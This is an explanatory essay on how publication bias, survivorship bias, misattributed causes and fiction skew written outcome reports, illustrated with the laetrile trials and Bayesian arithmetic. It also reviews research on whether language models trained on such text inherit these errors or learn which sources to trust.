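# How publication bias, folk beliefs and fiction distort what texts say about causes, and whether language models can correct for it

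## How written records of what people did can mislead

An outcome report is a text that records what someone did and what followed. Examples include reports of clinical trials, product reviews, memoirs and a neighbour's online post about curing his cold. People learn much of what they know about cause and effect from such texts, and a language model, a program that learns by predicting text, learns nearly all of it from them. The reports are a skewed sample of what happened, and researchers disagree about whether a model trained on them reproduces the skew or learns to correct for it.

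Laetrile is a good first case because someone looked for the missing reports, which is rarely done. It is a purified form of amygdalin, a compound in apricot pits that can release cyanide in the body. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Laetrile/Amygdalin (PDQ®)*, a summary for health professionals, more than 70,000 people in the United States had reportedly taken it for cancer by 1978. Anecdotes of recovery were plentiful, and that year the institute asked for the best of them. *Special report on Laetrile* (Ellison, Byar and Newell, 1978) describes how it wrote to 385,000 physicians and 70,000 other health professionals and contacted pro-laetrile groups, asking only for cases where the patient seemed to have benefited. It received 93 cases, 26 of them too poorly documented to use. Twelve oncologists reviewed the rest alongside records of chemotherapy and of no treatment, without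 knowing which was which. They judged that six courses of laetrile had produced a response, two complete and four partial.

Six cases were enough for the institute to sponsor trials. In the main one, in 1982, doctors copied the doses and diet that laetrile practitioners used. Of 175 patients whose results they could evaluate, one had a partial response, which lasted ten weeks. Seven months after the injections ended, the cancer had progressed in every patient. The trial had no untreated comparison group, so it cannot exclude a slight slowing of the disease, but it shows that tumours hardly ever shrank, which a reader of the anecdotes alone would not have guessed.

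### Experiments at second hand

A language model in training has only text to learn from, so it can't run a trial to check a doubtful anecdote, as a doctor can. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it predicts each next word in a vast body of text a little better. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Text in context, meaning in the prompt, leaves the weights unchanged and influences only the answers that follow it. A finished model with the right tools can run some experiments of its own, but it starts with what it learned from other people's reports.

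The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that a system that only fits observed data can learn associations but not causes. For example, it can learn that people who take vitamins live longer without learning whether the vitamins contribute. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that text is full of interventions, and that a reader of an experiment still gets evidence from an intervention. They trained a small neural network to imitate an expert who changed five linked variables one at a time and then used the findings to push a chosen variable as high as possible. In the training examples, variable D never influenced variable E. In the test, D strongly influenced E, and the network, now running its own experiments, found the link and earned close to the best possible reward. A language model without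 any fine-tuning did something similar in words from four worked examples, as long as the examples included explanations or reasoning. However, the expert's log was complete and accurate, with no failed trials left out.

Messier text also carries causal information. In *End-To-End Causal Effect Estimation from Unstructured Natural Language Data*, Dhawan, Cotta and Ullrich (2024) used language models to extract the relevant variables from ordinary writing, then fed them into standard statistical estimators. Their estimates came within 3 percentage points of the known effects, including effects from real clinical trials. The method depends on "appropriate causal assumptions", which a poorly selected set of reports can violate. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that causal language in scientific text tracks real causes because the writers understand them. But people can also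 write fluently about causes they have wrong. One theory from laetrile's promoters, for example, was that cancer is a vitamin deficiency and laetrile is the missing vitamin.

### Four distortions

Written records mislead in four main ways: some reports never get written, some are written only by survivors, some sincere writers name the wrong cause, and some texts were never meant to be true. Missing reports are a familiar problem in science, where a researcher finds nothing and moves on, or an editor turns the paper down. This leads to publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than studies with null results, which show no statistically significant effect. Leng and Leng, in *Unintended Consequences*, trace the nickname "file drawer problem" to the psychologist Robert Rosenthal in 1979. Doctors' anecdotes also favor successes. *The clinical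 case report* cites a survey of the *Lancet* in which only 5% of case reports described a treatment that failed. Patients' anecdotes have the same bias. De Barra, Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *How Feedback Biases Give Ineffective Medical Treatments a Good Reputation*, concluded from online reviews that people whose treatment went well are more inclined to post about it.

People also leave events unrecorded because the outcome was dull. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned the assumption that people write about actions and outcomes as often as these occur. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes the usual pattern, in which writers focus on the unusual and leave the ordinary unsaid. This makes it harder to learn about causes from text. Judging a remedy requires knowing its contingency, the difference between how often people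 recover after using it and how often they recover without it. The second rate is hard to estimate from written reports because hardly anyone writes that a cold went away by itself.

Survivorship bias is the error of judging an action only by the people who survived it, because the others left no record. Journals can recover some unpublished studies by accepting null results, but patients who died while taking laetrile can't write testimonials. Someone else has to record what happened to them, as the trial doctors did.

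Sincere reports can also name the wrong cause. In a 1953 series of 44 laetrile patients, most of those whose cancer reportedly regressed had received radiation or chemotherapy recently or were receiving it at the time. In the 1982 trial, 20% of patients claimed some relief of symptoms. Any of them could truthfully have written that they took laetrile and felt better. *Post Hoc Bias in Treatment Decisions* found in a survey that people wanted to continue a treatment when some improvement had followed it, even though the improvement might have come anyway. It warns that the same bias may lead them to recommend the treatment to others. Collecting more such testimonials does not help, because each one rests on the same inference that the treatment caused the improvement.

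Finally, some texts were never meant to be true. Novels, satire and invented examples describe actions and outcomes, and a reader who loses track of the genre may mistake them for fact. Leng and Leng describe a made-up reference that the publisher Elsevier put in a style guide to show authors how to format a citation. By 2019 it had been cited more than 480 times. Thirteen linked journal papers cited it to support the claim that a compound called rutin dilutes the blood and lowers blood pressure.

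A single testimonial can have several of these faults, and each needs a different correction. To correct for missing reports, readers have to estimate what is missing. To correct a wrong cause, they have to compare the outcome with that of people who did nothing, whereas with fiction they only have to recognise it.

### Weighing a report

Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for how far a report should move a reader's belief. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, introduce it with a pregnancy test. The maker counts how often the test comes up positive for women who are pregnant (the hit rate) and for women who are not (the false-positive rate). Dividing the one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, and the rule is then a multiplication:

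odds after the report = odds before the report × (hit rate ÷ false-positive rate)

The same calculation applies when a witness replaces the test. Suppose a remedy has a 20% chance of working, and the witness will say "it worked" with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it does not. Out of 1,000 such remedies, 200 work and get 180 favourable reports, while 800 do not work and get 240. So 180 of the 420 favourable reports are right, about 43%. A favourable report raises the odds that the remedy works from 1:4 to 3:4, which more than doubles the probability that it works but still leaves it more likely not to.

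If a useless remedy's probability of getting a favourable report is 0.9 instead of 0.3, the useless remedies get 720 favourable reports. The chance that a favourably reported remedy works is then 180 in 900, or 20%, the same as before the report. This can happen even when the witness is honest. If a cold always clears up and the patient always credits the remedy, every report will be favourable whether or not the remedy works, so the reports give no information about the remedy.

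Models do not reliably follow this rule even when the prompt states how accurate the source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, multiple-choice questions with a note giving a predictor's choice and its stated accuracy. An accuracy of 25% is chance on these questions, so the note should have changed nothing, but both models shifted substantially towards the predictor's option. They did so even at a stated accuracy of 0%, which should have ruled the option out, and they shifted more at 1% than at 5%.

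Further reports multiply the odds again if they are independent. A second witness as reliable as the first would raise the probability from 43% to 69%. But the web contains many copied posts, and a copy of the first witness's post would leave the probability at 43%.

The harder problem is that nobody has counted the witness's hits and false positives. Hahn and colleagues compare two ways a reader can deal with not knowing a source's reliability. The reader can assume a fixed, moderate reliability, such as sources being right 66% of the time, or can trust a source less whenever it contradicts what the reader already believes. In their simulations the two strategies were about equally accurate, but the second drove some agents to near-certainty in opposite directions, even when the agents never communicated. They note that rough guesses about reliability often do little damage, as long as the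 reader has the direction of the evidence right and the pieces of evidence are independent. Selective reporting can make a reader get the direction wrong.

### What silence is worth

*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) explains that a missing report has its own likelihood ratio. Suppose people write up 90% of their successes and 10% of their failures, and that 20% of attempts succeed. Of 1,000 attempts, 20 of the 200 successes and 720 of the 800 failures go unreported. If we know that someone tried but hear nothing more, the chance that the attempt failed rises from 80% to 97%. The written reports cover 180 successes and 80 failures, so a reader who counts them will put the success rate at 69%, more than three times the true rate.

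A missing record is not always evidence that nothing happened. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of a cabin in the snow. If someone looks for bear tracks and finds none, that is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying at the cabin covers up any tracks that appear, bare snow is equally likely whether or not a bear came, so it is not evidence. Not having seen tracks is also no evidence for someone who never went outside to look. The cancer institute did ask for laetrile cases, and 93 came. If the drug had visibly helped even 1% of its 70,000 users, there would have been 700 to send in. This inference is weaker because doctors giving an unapproved drug had a motive to keep quiet about successes too, much like the friend covering the tracks.

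Readers who ignore unpublished studies can become more confident in a false claim as they read more papers. Nissen and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled readers who apply Bayes' theorem correctly to published studies but forget the unpublished ones. Suppose tests give a false positive 5% of the time and miss a true effect 40% of the time, and journals publish every positive result but only one negative in ten. (The real ratio for one set of antidepressant trials was close to this.) A thousand tests of a false claim yield 50 positives, all published, and 950 negatives, of which 95 are published. The reader multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12 for each published positive (0.6 ÷ 0.05) and divides them by about 2.4 for each published negative (0.95 ÷ 0.4). Fifty multiplications by 12 easily outweigh 95 divisions by 2.4, so the reader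 ends up convinced of the false claim even though about two thirds of the published results were negative.

A reader who knew the one-in-ten rule would multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 2.7 for each published positive result and divide them by more than 10 for each published negative one. That reader would reject the claim after reading the same 145 papers. Readers can make this correction only if they know how often failures go unpublished, and they can seldom work out that rate from the published papers.

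It is unclear how close models come to making such corrections. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at giving reliable sources more weight. Models also responded slightly more to a source's popularity than to its reliability. The correlation between a source's reliability and how far it shifted a model's view was about 0.09. The correlation rose to 0.46 when reliability was measured by the models' own ratings, so those ratings seem to be much of the problem.

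One view is that a model trained to predict flawed reports learns their errors about what causes what. Another is that predicting many kinds of text teaches a model which kinds are often wrong, so it learns to give them less weight. A third is that some distortions leave no trace in the text, so a model can't correct them by training on more text.

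## The case that models inherit the errors of the record

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting its text well, whether or not the text is true. Suppose seven in ten web pages on knuckle-cracking say it causes arthritis, and the other three say it doesn't. The best-scoring model assigns about 70% probability to the arthritis answer, and a model that always gave the true answer would score worse. People who think models inherit the errors of the record therefore expect a model that predicts text better to repeat the common errors in the text more faithfully.

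### Imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) were the first to state this view systematically, in *TruthfulQA*, a paper that introduced a set of test questions. They distinguish two reasons why a model might give a false answer. The first is that it has not learned a skill well enough. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's model GPT-3 gave 14812 (the answer is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough, and a bigger model should do better. The second is that the training text makes a false answer likely, for example that coughing can stop a heart attack. They call this an imitative falsehood. A bigger model learns the text more closely, so it should produce more of these.

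The test has 817 short questions, in 38 categories, that some people would get wrong. Lin and colleagues tried the first batch on the largest GPT-3 and threw out the questions it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" passed. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of the questions. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, reached 58%.

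Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. With the standard prompt, the GPT-3 model with 350 million weights gave truthful answers to 37% of questions, and the model with 175 billion weights did so for 20%. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version gave a description of a mirror, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

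Some of this decline occurred because the small models gave fewer informative answers. The smallest GPT-3 gave an informative answer 73% of the time and the largest 98%, and only about one in five of each model's informative answers was true. On these figures, the largest model was wrong more often mainly because it gave more informative answers. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not give vague replies, although no model did significantly better than guessing on that version.

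Because the filtering also biased the questions against GPT-3, Lin and colleagues point to GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that was not used in the filtering and whose larger models also did worse. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. So the form of the questions probably did not cause the models' errors.

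The decline with size did not last. A later appendix reports on four newer models, three of them tested at several sizes, and in those three the largest versions were improving again. OpenAI had fine-tuned InstructGPT on human preferences, Anthropic had trained a prompt asking for honest answers into its model, and DeepMind had filtered Gopher's training text more heavily towards scientific sources. Without the built-in prompt, Anthropic's model still showed the decline. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* found that by 2026 bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones.

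The finding that larger models are less truthful is therefore about the models of 2020 and 2021, which did little besides imitate the web. The explanation for it, that models repeat the errors in their training text, has held up better. Each of the three changes either altered that text or trained the model to do something other than predict it, and Lin and colleagues had recommended fine-tuning for the latter purpose. The errors were also fairly easy to correct, because someone has published the right answer to nearly all of the questions. Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions was the source for several, but there is no similar page for studies that were never published.

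### A literature of successes

Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, applies the argument to those missing studies. In one comparison Lee cites, 96% of standard psychology papers reported positive results, against 44% of papers that the journal had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. Lee concludes that a model trained on standard papers will treat success as the usual result of an experiment. It may then overestimate the chances of a proposed line of research, or be too lenient on a flawed paper when a journal uses it as a reviewer.

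The paper proposes two tests but runs neither. In the first, a researcher would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show models only what was known when each trial began, and ask how likely each was to succeed. Lee expects the models to overestimate the failed trials' chances of success. The second test would use the same trials but vary the extra material in the prompt: none, related successes, related failures, both, or both with an analysis of why the failures happened. Lee predicts that adding only the successes will make the forecasts worse than adding nothing.

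To show optimism, the first test would need to compare the average forecast with the actual success rate. If 30% of trials succeed, a forecaster who gives each one a 30% chance is not optimistic, even though every failed trial received a forecast well above zero. Lee's main measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve, can't detect optimism because it depends only on whether successful trials received higher forecasts than failed ones. A model that added 20 points to every forecast would get the same score. Many completed trials have also published their results, so a model may remember the outcomes, and it would be safer to use trials that finished after the model's training ended.

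A model trained on a skewed literature won't necessarily be skewed either, because scientists also write about how often science fails. Lee writes that over 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials never win approval, and a model trained on that sentence has some of the information it needs to correct for the missing failures. The closest thing to direct evidence in Lee's paper is a chemistry study in which adding failed reactions to a language model's training improved its predictions. The study shows that failures carry information, but it doesn't measure how much their absence had misled the model. Lee describes the central claim as "an argument, not a demonstrated fact".

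### The null result gap

Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, tries to put numbers on the problem. The paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is about "AI scientist" systems, which search the literature, propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up and review the results. Its basic quantity is:

null result gap = share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful − share of them that hold up

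For psychology, Chauhan calculates the gap as 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from the Open Science Collaboration, which in 2015 repeated 100 psychology studies and confirmed about 36% of them. Chauhan assumes the 0.92 and cites no source for it. The paper also gives rough gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

One of Chauhan's inputs for drug discovery is wrong. Chauhan says Begley and Ellis, in their 2012 article on attempts to repeat landmark cancer studies, reported that 11 of 53 were confirmed. The article gives 6 of 53, which is 11%, so Chauhan probably mistook the percentage for the count. Correcting the error would strengthen Chauhan's case, because it lowers the share of studies that held up from 21% to 11% and would widen the gap.

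A bigger problem is that the definition counts a finding as false if someone failed to repeat it, and repeat studies miss some true effects. Suppose they missed 30% of true effects and wrongly confirmed 5% of false ones. A literature in which 48% of findings were true would then have a replication rate of about 36%, and the gap for psychology would be 0.44 instead of 0.56.

Despite its name, the gap also doesn't measure missing null results. It measures how far a reader would go wrong by taking every published success at face value. Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 300 are true. Its tests never err, and its journals publish only positive results. Every published claim is then true and the gap is zero, but 700 null results are missing. A reader of the journals would think that hypotheses in this field always succeed, which is the mistake Lee is worried about.

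### Three multipliers

Chauhan then argues that an AI scientist makes the gap worse in three stages. Its search step finds papers that resemble the hypothesis, and those tend to be the supportive ones. Its writing step turns mixed evidence into a cleaner story, and its reviewing step rewards confident, novel claims. Chauhan gives each stage a multiplier and takes the product, called the amplification index:

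1.4 (search) × 1.3 (writing) × 1.2 (reviewing) ≈ 2.18

Nobody has measured these multipliers in a working system. Chauhan calls them first-order estimates and derives them loosely from research on related questions. The 1.4 is based partly on a study in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. But that selection happens before a system searches the literature, and the gap already reflects it. The 1.2 is based on findings that models acting as judges favour longer answers and whichever answer comes first, not on findings that they favour positive results.

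The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, but a step that searches for failed replications should get a multiplier below 1. The index therefore can't show whether a system amplifies or reduces the bias, because it assumes that no step reduces it.

The definition of the index is also unclear. Chauhan first defines it as the product of the three multipliers, 2.18, then uses the same symbol for that product times the psychology gap (0.56 × 2.18 ≈ 1.22). This result is too large to be a difference between two shares, which cannot exceed 1. Chauhan accepts that it is not a probability and reads it as a sign that the system has almost no pressure left to report failures.

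Applying the multipliers to odds, as in Bayes' theorem, avoids the impossible number. A literature that is 92% positive has odds of 11.5 to 1. Multiplying by 2.18 gives about 25 to 1, or 96% positive, and the gap grows from 0.56 to 0.60. By this calculation, the three stages add very little because the literature was already almost entirely positive.

Chauhan's mechanism can be right even if the arithmetic is wrong, and the best illustration of it uses no multipliers. Ego depletion is the theory that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for a while. Psychologists published many experiments supporting the theory before a large replication across several laboratories found little support for it in 2016. A system that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose a new treatment based on ego depletion, with real citations and no invented facts, and an automated reviewer could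 approve it. A better search would find the replication, though, because it has been published.

Chauhan also fears a loop in which papers that models helped to write become the evidence for later models. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging language in machine-learning papers has been 22.8% less common since language models came into use, while assertive language has held steady. This would fit with models removing cautions from the papers they help to write, but a comparison of two periods can't rule out other changes in how people write.

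### Claims broader than the studies behind them

The evidence is stronger for Chauhan's writing stage than for the other two. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways a summary can widen a claim: turning a result about particular patients into a statement about a whole category, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a description into a recommendation. One trial found that the drug dulaglutide, at two stated doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. In its summary, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug an "effective and safe treatment option" for them.

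Across all ten models, the odds that a summary of an abstract contained such a generalised conclusion were about twice those for the abstract itself. For full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries from three models with those that experts write for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

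The paper's best-known figure, that models overgeneralise in 26–73% of cases, covers only three of the ten models. Chauhan quotes it as if it applied to language models in general and uses it to support the multiplier of 1.3. The figure is based on 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many more of the summaries contained one, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

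| Model | Plain request | Told to be accurate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |

The instruction backfired for every model Peters and Chin-Yee tried it on except Claude. None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts, and neither did GPT-3.5. The criteria were also strict enough that changing "did not result in" to "does not increase" counts as widening a claim, even where the evidence would justify it, because the researchers compared summaries with the original wording and did not judge the science.

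It is unclear whether models inherit this habit from their training texts. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee suggests that they may, since human experts overgeneralise too. Peters replies that many of the originals contained no such generalisation until a model summarised them. Differences between models also count against a simple version of the theory. LLaMA and Claude presumably learned from much of the same scientific literature, yet LLaMA widened claims constantly, while Claude did so hardly more than the original researchers had. Peters and Chin-Yee think fine-tuning may be responsible, because the people who rate answers may prefer confident, widely applicable ones.

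In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed one-sentence research conclusions to 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The models rated unqualified statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" as broader and more credible than most scientists did. If models rate the broad version of a claim as more credible, that could help explain why they write it, though the study did not test this link.

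*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined long research reports by seven systems. A model compared each main conclusion with the documents the report cited. It flagged 23–32% of conclusions by two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as materially stronger than the evidence, and 85–93% of those by Google's Gemini Deep Research. These rates are probably too high, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the model's flags in a sample.

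The systems overstated conclusions partly because they had opened few of the documents they cited. On one set of questions, the smaller GPT-5.6 model opened 19% of its cited documents and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for the GPT model and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone had a much smaller effect.

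A model that reads only a paper's abstract can pass on its authors' overconfidence. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, where authors tend to put their doubts. The study used one model and a single publisher's journals, but it is a clear example of a model inheriting a slant that was already in the text.

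Other overstatements come from the model. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six leading systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions, taken from newly accepted papers that the systems could not look up. When GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly said no for 98% of the questions, but in ordinary answers it plainly said that no one had studied the question for only 8%. The systems often claimed that some earlier paper had nearly settled the question. Of 43 such claims, 34 were wrong. When Zyskind had the same systems check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims.

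Across 22 models, the more capable ones gave more accurate yes-or-no judgments but also had a wider gap between those judgments and their ordinary answers. Lin and colleagues had expected bigger models to say more false things because bigger models learn common errors better. These models could identify most of their errors when asked to check, so mistaken beliefs absorbed from the literature don't explain those errors well.

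## The case that models learn which sources to trust

Suppose again that seven in ten web pages on knuckle-cracking say it causes arthritis, but that those seven are forum posts and the other three are on medical sites. A model that ignores the kind of site does best by giving the arthritis answer a 70% probability. Its average training penalty is about 0.88 bits per page, where one bit is the penalty for guessing a fair coin toss. A model that recognises the kind of site can predict each page's answer almost perfectly. Training therefore rewards the model for identifying the kind of site, even if nobody marked any page as right or wrong.

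That only teaches the model who says what. To explain how it could also learn who is right, the argument adds that some writers' claims help to predict other texts. If an encyclopedia says a politician was born in Lyon, then interviews, obituaries and quiz questions will probably agree. A claim from an anonymous message board often matches nothing else. A model that relies more on the encyclopedia's claims than on the board's will predict the rest of its training text better, so learning to predict would also teach it which sources are reliable.

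### Two random tags

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested the further step in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They took 4,000 famous people from a database and replaced most of their names with meaningless aliases such as "xyz". Some training documents were definitions, each a tag followed by an alias and a name, such as "xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings that meant nothing to the model beforehand. Other documents were questions and answers that used only the alias. For example, one might ask what xyz did and give the answer "queen".

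The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, in two stages. The training text for the first stage included definitions, which identified placeholder names such as abc as particular people, and questions and answers about those names. The definitions for about 1,000 people had a reliable tag and always agreed with the answers, while those for another 1,000 had an unreliable tag and never agreed. For example, an unreliable definition might identify abc as Socrates when the answers about abc described someone who lived in the UK. Each definition and each question was a separate document, so the model had to connect them across its training text.

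The second stage contained only correct definitions, about 320 with each tag, which gave new aliases for new people. The researchers then asked questions about these aliases, and the model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. It had learned in the first stage how much to rely on later text, hence the paper's term "meta-learning", or learning how to learn. The second stage did not reward this, because it had no questions that the definitions could help answer.

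The model had also learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. It could reproduce what an unreliable source said and still make less use of it elsewhere. This counts against the usual assumption in the case for inherited errors, that a model which predicts a false statement well will also repeat it as an answer.

The effect was small, though. Among Pythia models, it became noticeable only at 1 billion weights, perhaps because smaller models had learned too little about the famous people to detect a contradiction. It also mostly vanished unless the name came last in the definition, which fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Krasheninnikov and colleagues reproduced the effect in other models, including the 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2, but all their datasets were artificial.

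One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model had learned to trust a source. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the unreliable one, by a wider margin than before. But it did best on definitions with a third tag that it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain. On that test, the first stage seems to have taught the model to discount a bad source but not to favour a good one. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the new one.

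How the discounting works is also unclear. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations while it answered a question, and the classifier could not identify which tag the definition had carried. So the model probably does not retrieve the source when it answers. Discounting more likely happens during training. Learning a definition with the reliable tag tended to change the weights in a way that also helped with questions about that person, and this was less true of the unreliable tag. If models generally retain claims but not their sources, they will have difficulty revising a claim when its source later turns out to be unreliable.

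The model learned what the tags meant from their track record. In a side experiment, the researchers skipped the first stage and used the words "is" and "is not" as tags. The model had absorbed the "is" definitions better on questions that asked for names, but not on questions about facts such as the person's country, so a warning in plain words may be a weaker signal than a history of being wrong.

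### Two news outlets

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran a similar test with more realistic sources and a much larger model, the 175-billion-weight version of GPT-3. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also contained unsourced descriptions, each matching one outlet's version. They then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

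The model gave TechNews's version for 98% of the new chatbots when the unsourced descriptions always matched TechNews, 100% when they matched it 90% of the time, and 92% when they matched it 75% of the time. When they matched it 50% of the time, so that neither outlet was more reliable, the model gave TechNews's version for 60%. Siding with the more reliable outlet nearly every time is the right policy. If TechNews is right about 75% of chatbots and BusinessNews about the rest, a reader who always follows TechNews will be right 75% of the time, while one who follows TechNews for a random 75% of chatbots and BusinessNews for the others will be right only 62.5% of the time.

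But the model only had to repeat a description. Early runs that required it to behave like the chatbot described by the more reliable outlet were inconclusive. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this experiment and the one with random tags as inference to an explanation. On this reading, the training data support one source's claims and contradict the other's, and the model infers the difference in reliability that would explain the pattern. A simpler reading of the TechNews result is that the model learned which outlet's descriptions resemble the unsourced ones. This experiment can't distinguish the two readings, because the more reliable outlet is also the one whose descriptions do so.

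### Truthful writers who resemble one another

A model can't learn the track record of every writer on the web, because most of them appear too rarely. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models group writers together. Writers who tend to be truthful may share a formal style or agree on certain facts, and a model can learn those features as a "truthful persona". If a new writer has the same features, the model can predict that they will be right on other subjects too. The paper defines "truthful" as consistent with what most experts in a field agree on.

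Their evidence from a real model comes from Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. They fine-tuned it further on true answers to four fifths of the questions in TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues' test of common misconceptions. Human judges then rated 58% of its answers to the remaining fifth truthful, up from 32%. Fine-tuning on false answers instead cut the figure to 7%. The questions dealt with unrelated facts, so the model could not have learned the answers to the remaining fifth from those it was trained on. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia did not help.

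Some of that improvement may be specific to the test, because "no" is often the right answer on it, as Joshi and colleagues note. On 83 misconceptions from another source, training on true answers raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers lowered it to 31%. There is therefore stronger evidence that a general habit of error spreads to new subjects than that a general habit of truthfulness does.

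The researchers built an artificial arithmetic with four symbols to find out what the training text must contain for a persona to form. Each symbol had a true meaning and a false one, such as addition and subtraction, so that 3 and 2 might give 5 or 1. Named writers produced equations, and each writer was usually right or usually wrong about a given symbol. A small model was trained from scratch on these equations, in which three of the writers used all four symbols and another four used only three. The researchers then tested what the model predicted for those four writers on the missing symbol.

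In one version of this world, two of the three fully observed writers were usually right about everything and the third was usually wrong. The model predicted true answers for a new writer who had been right about the other symbols and false answers for one who had been wrong. In another version, each observed writer was right about two symbols and wrong about the other two, with little overlap. The text still contained the true meaning of every symbol, but the model mostly predicted false answers for a new writer who had been right about all the other symbols, because the observed writer most like this one was wrong about the missing symbol.

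A model can therefore tell true statements from false ones this way only if truthful writers have something recognisable in common. It doesn't have to forget the false statements. Joshi and colleagues could read both the true and the false answer to an equation from the small model's activations, whichever kind of writer the model was imitating, so fine-tuning may only need to change which answer the model gives.

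### False statements in company

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so the shared feature need not be style. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to write next that the Earth is flat. They trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random, with no difference in wording that would identify the random ones.

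If a share ρ of the pairs is correct, a model that can tell from the first statement which kind of pair it is reading will reduce its penalty on the second. With many possible answers, the saving approaches:

saving in bits = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit when half of the pairs are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the small models learned to make the distinction. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps, and after about 7,500 their activations separated true statements from false ones. They then gave the correct answer a lower probability if the first statement had been false. The separation did not appear when there were no false pairs.

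The 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 showed the same sensitivity. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely than after two true ones. The model responds to signs of an unreliable writer by continuing as that writer would. This is good prediction if false statements tend to appear together, but a person asking a question needs the correct answer.

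The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked events as certainly real or certainly not. About 2% of the events were marked as not real, and two of these appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a union called off a strike would count as containing a "false" event, so the figures are weak evidence about whether inaccurate writers make several errors at once.

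### Errors that careful writers share

In Ravfogel and colleagues' model, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often in the training text. The reliable tag in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' study and the better outlet in Berglund and colleagues' study are the ones that agree with the other documents. The researchers wrote or selected those documents, so they could decide which claims the documents would support. On the web, where nobody has that control, if most pages repeat a folk belief, a source that repeats it will look more reliable on that subject than one that denies it.

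Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that truthful writers don't agree on every fact. A truthful persona therefore corrects a folk belief only to the extent that careful writers reject it. Suppose that 80% of careless writers on knuckle-cracking say it causes arthritis, and 60% of careful ones do. A model that imitates only the careful writers will still give the wrong answer 60% of the time.

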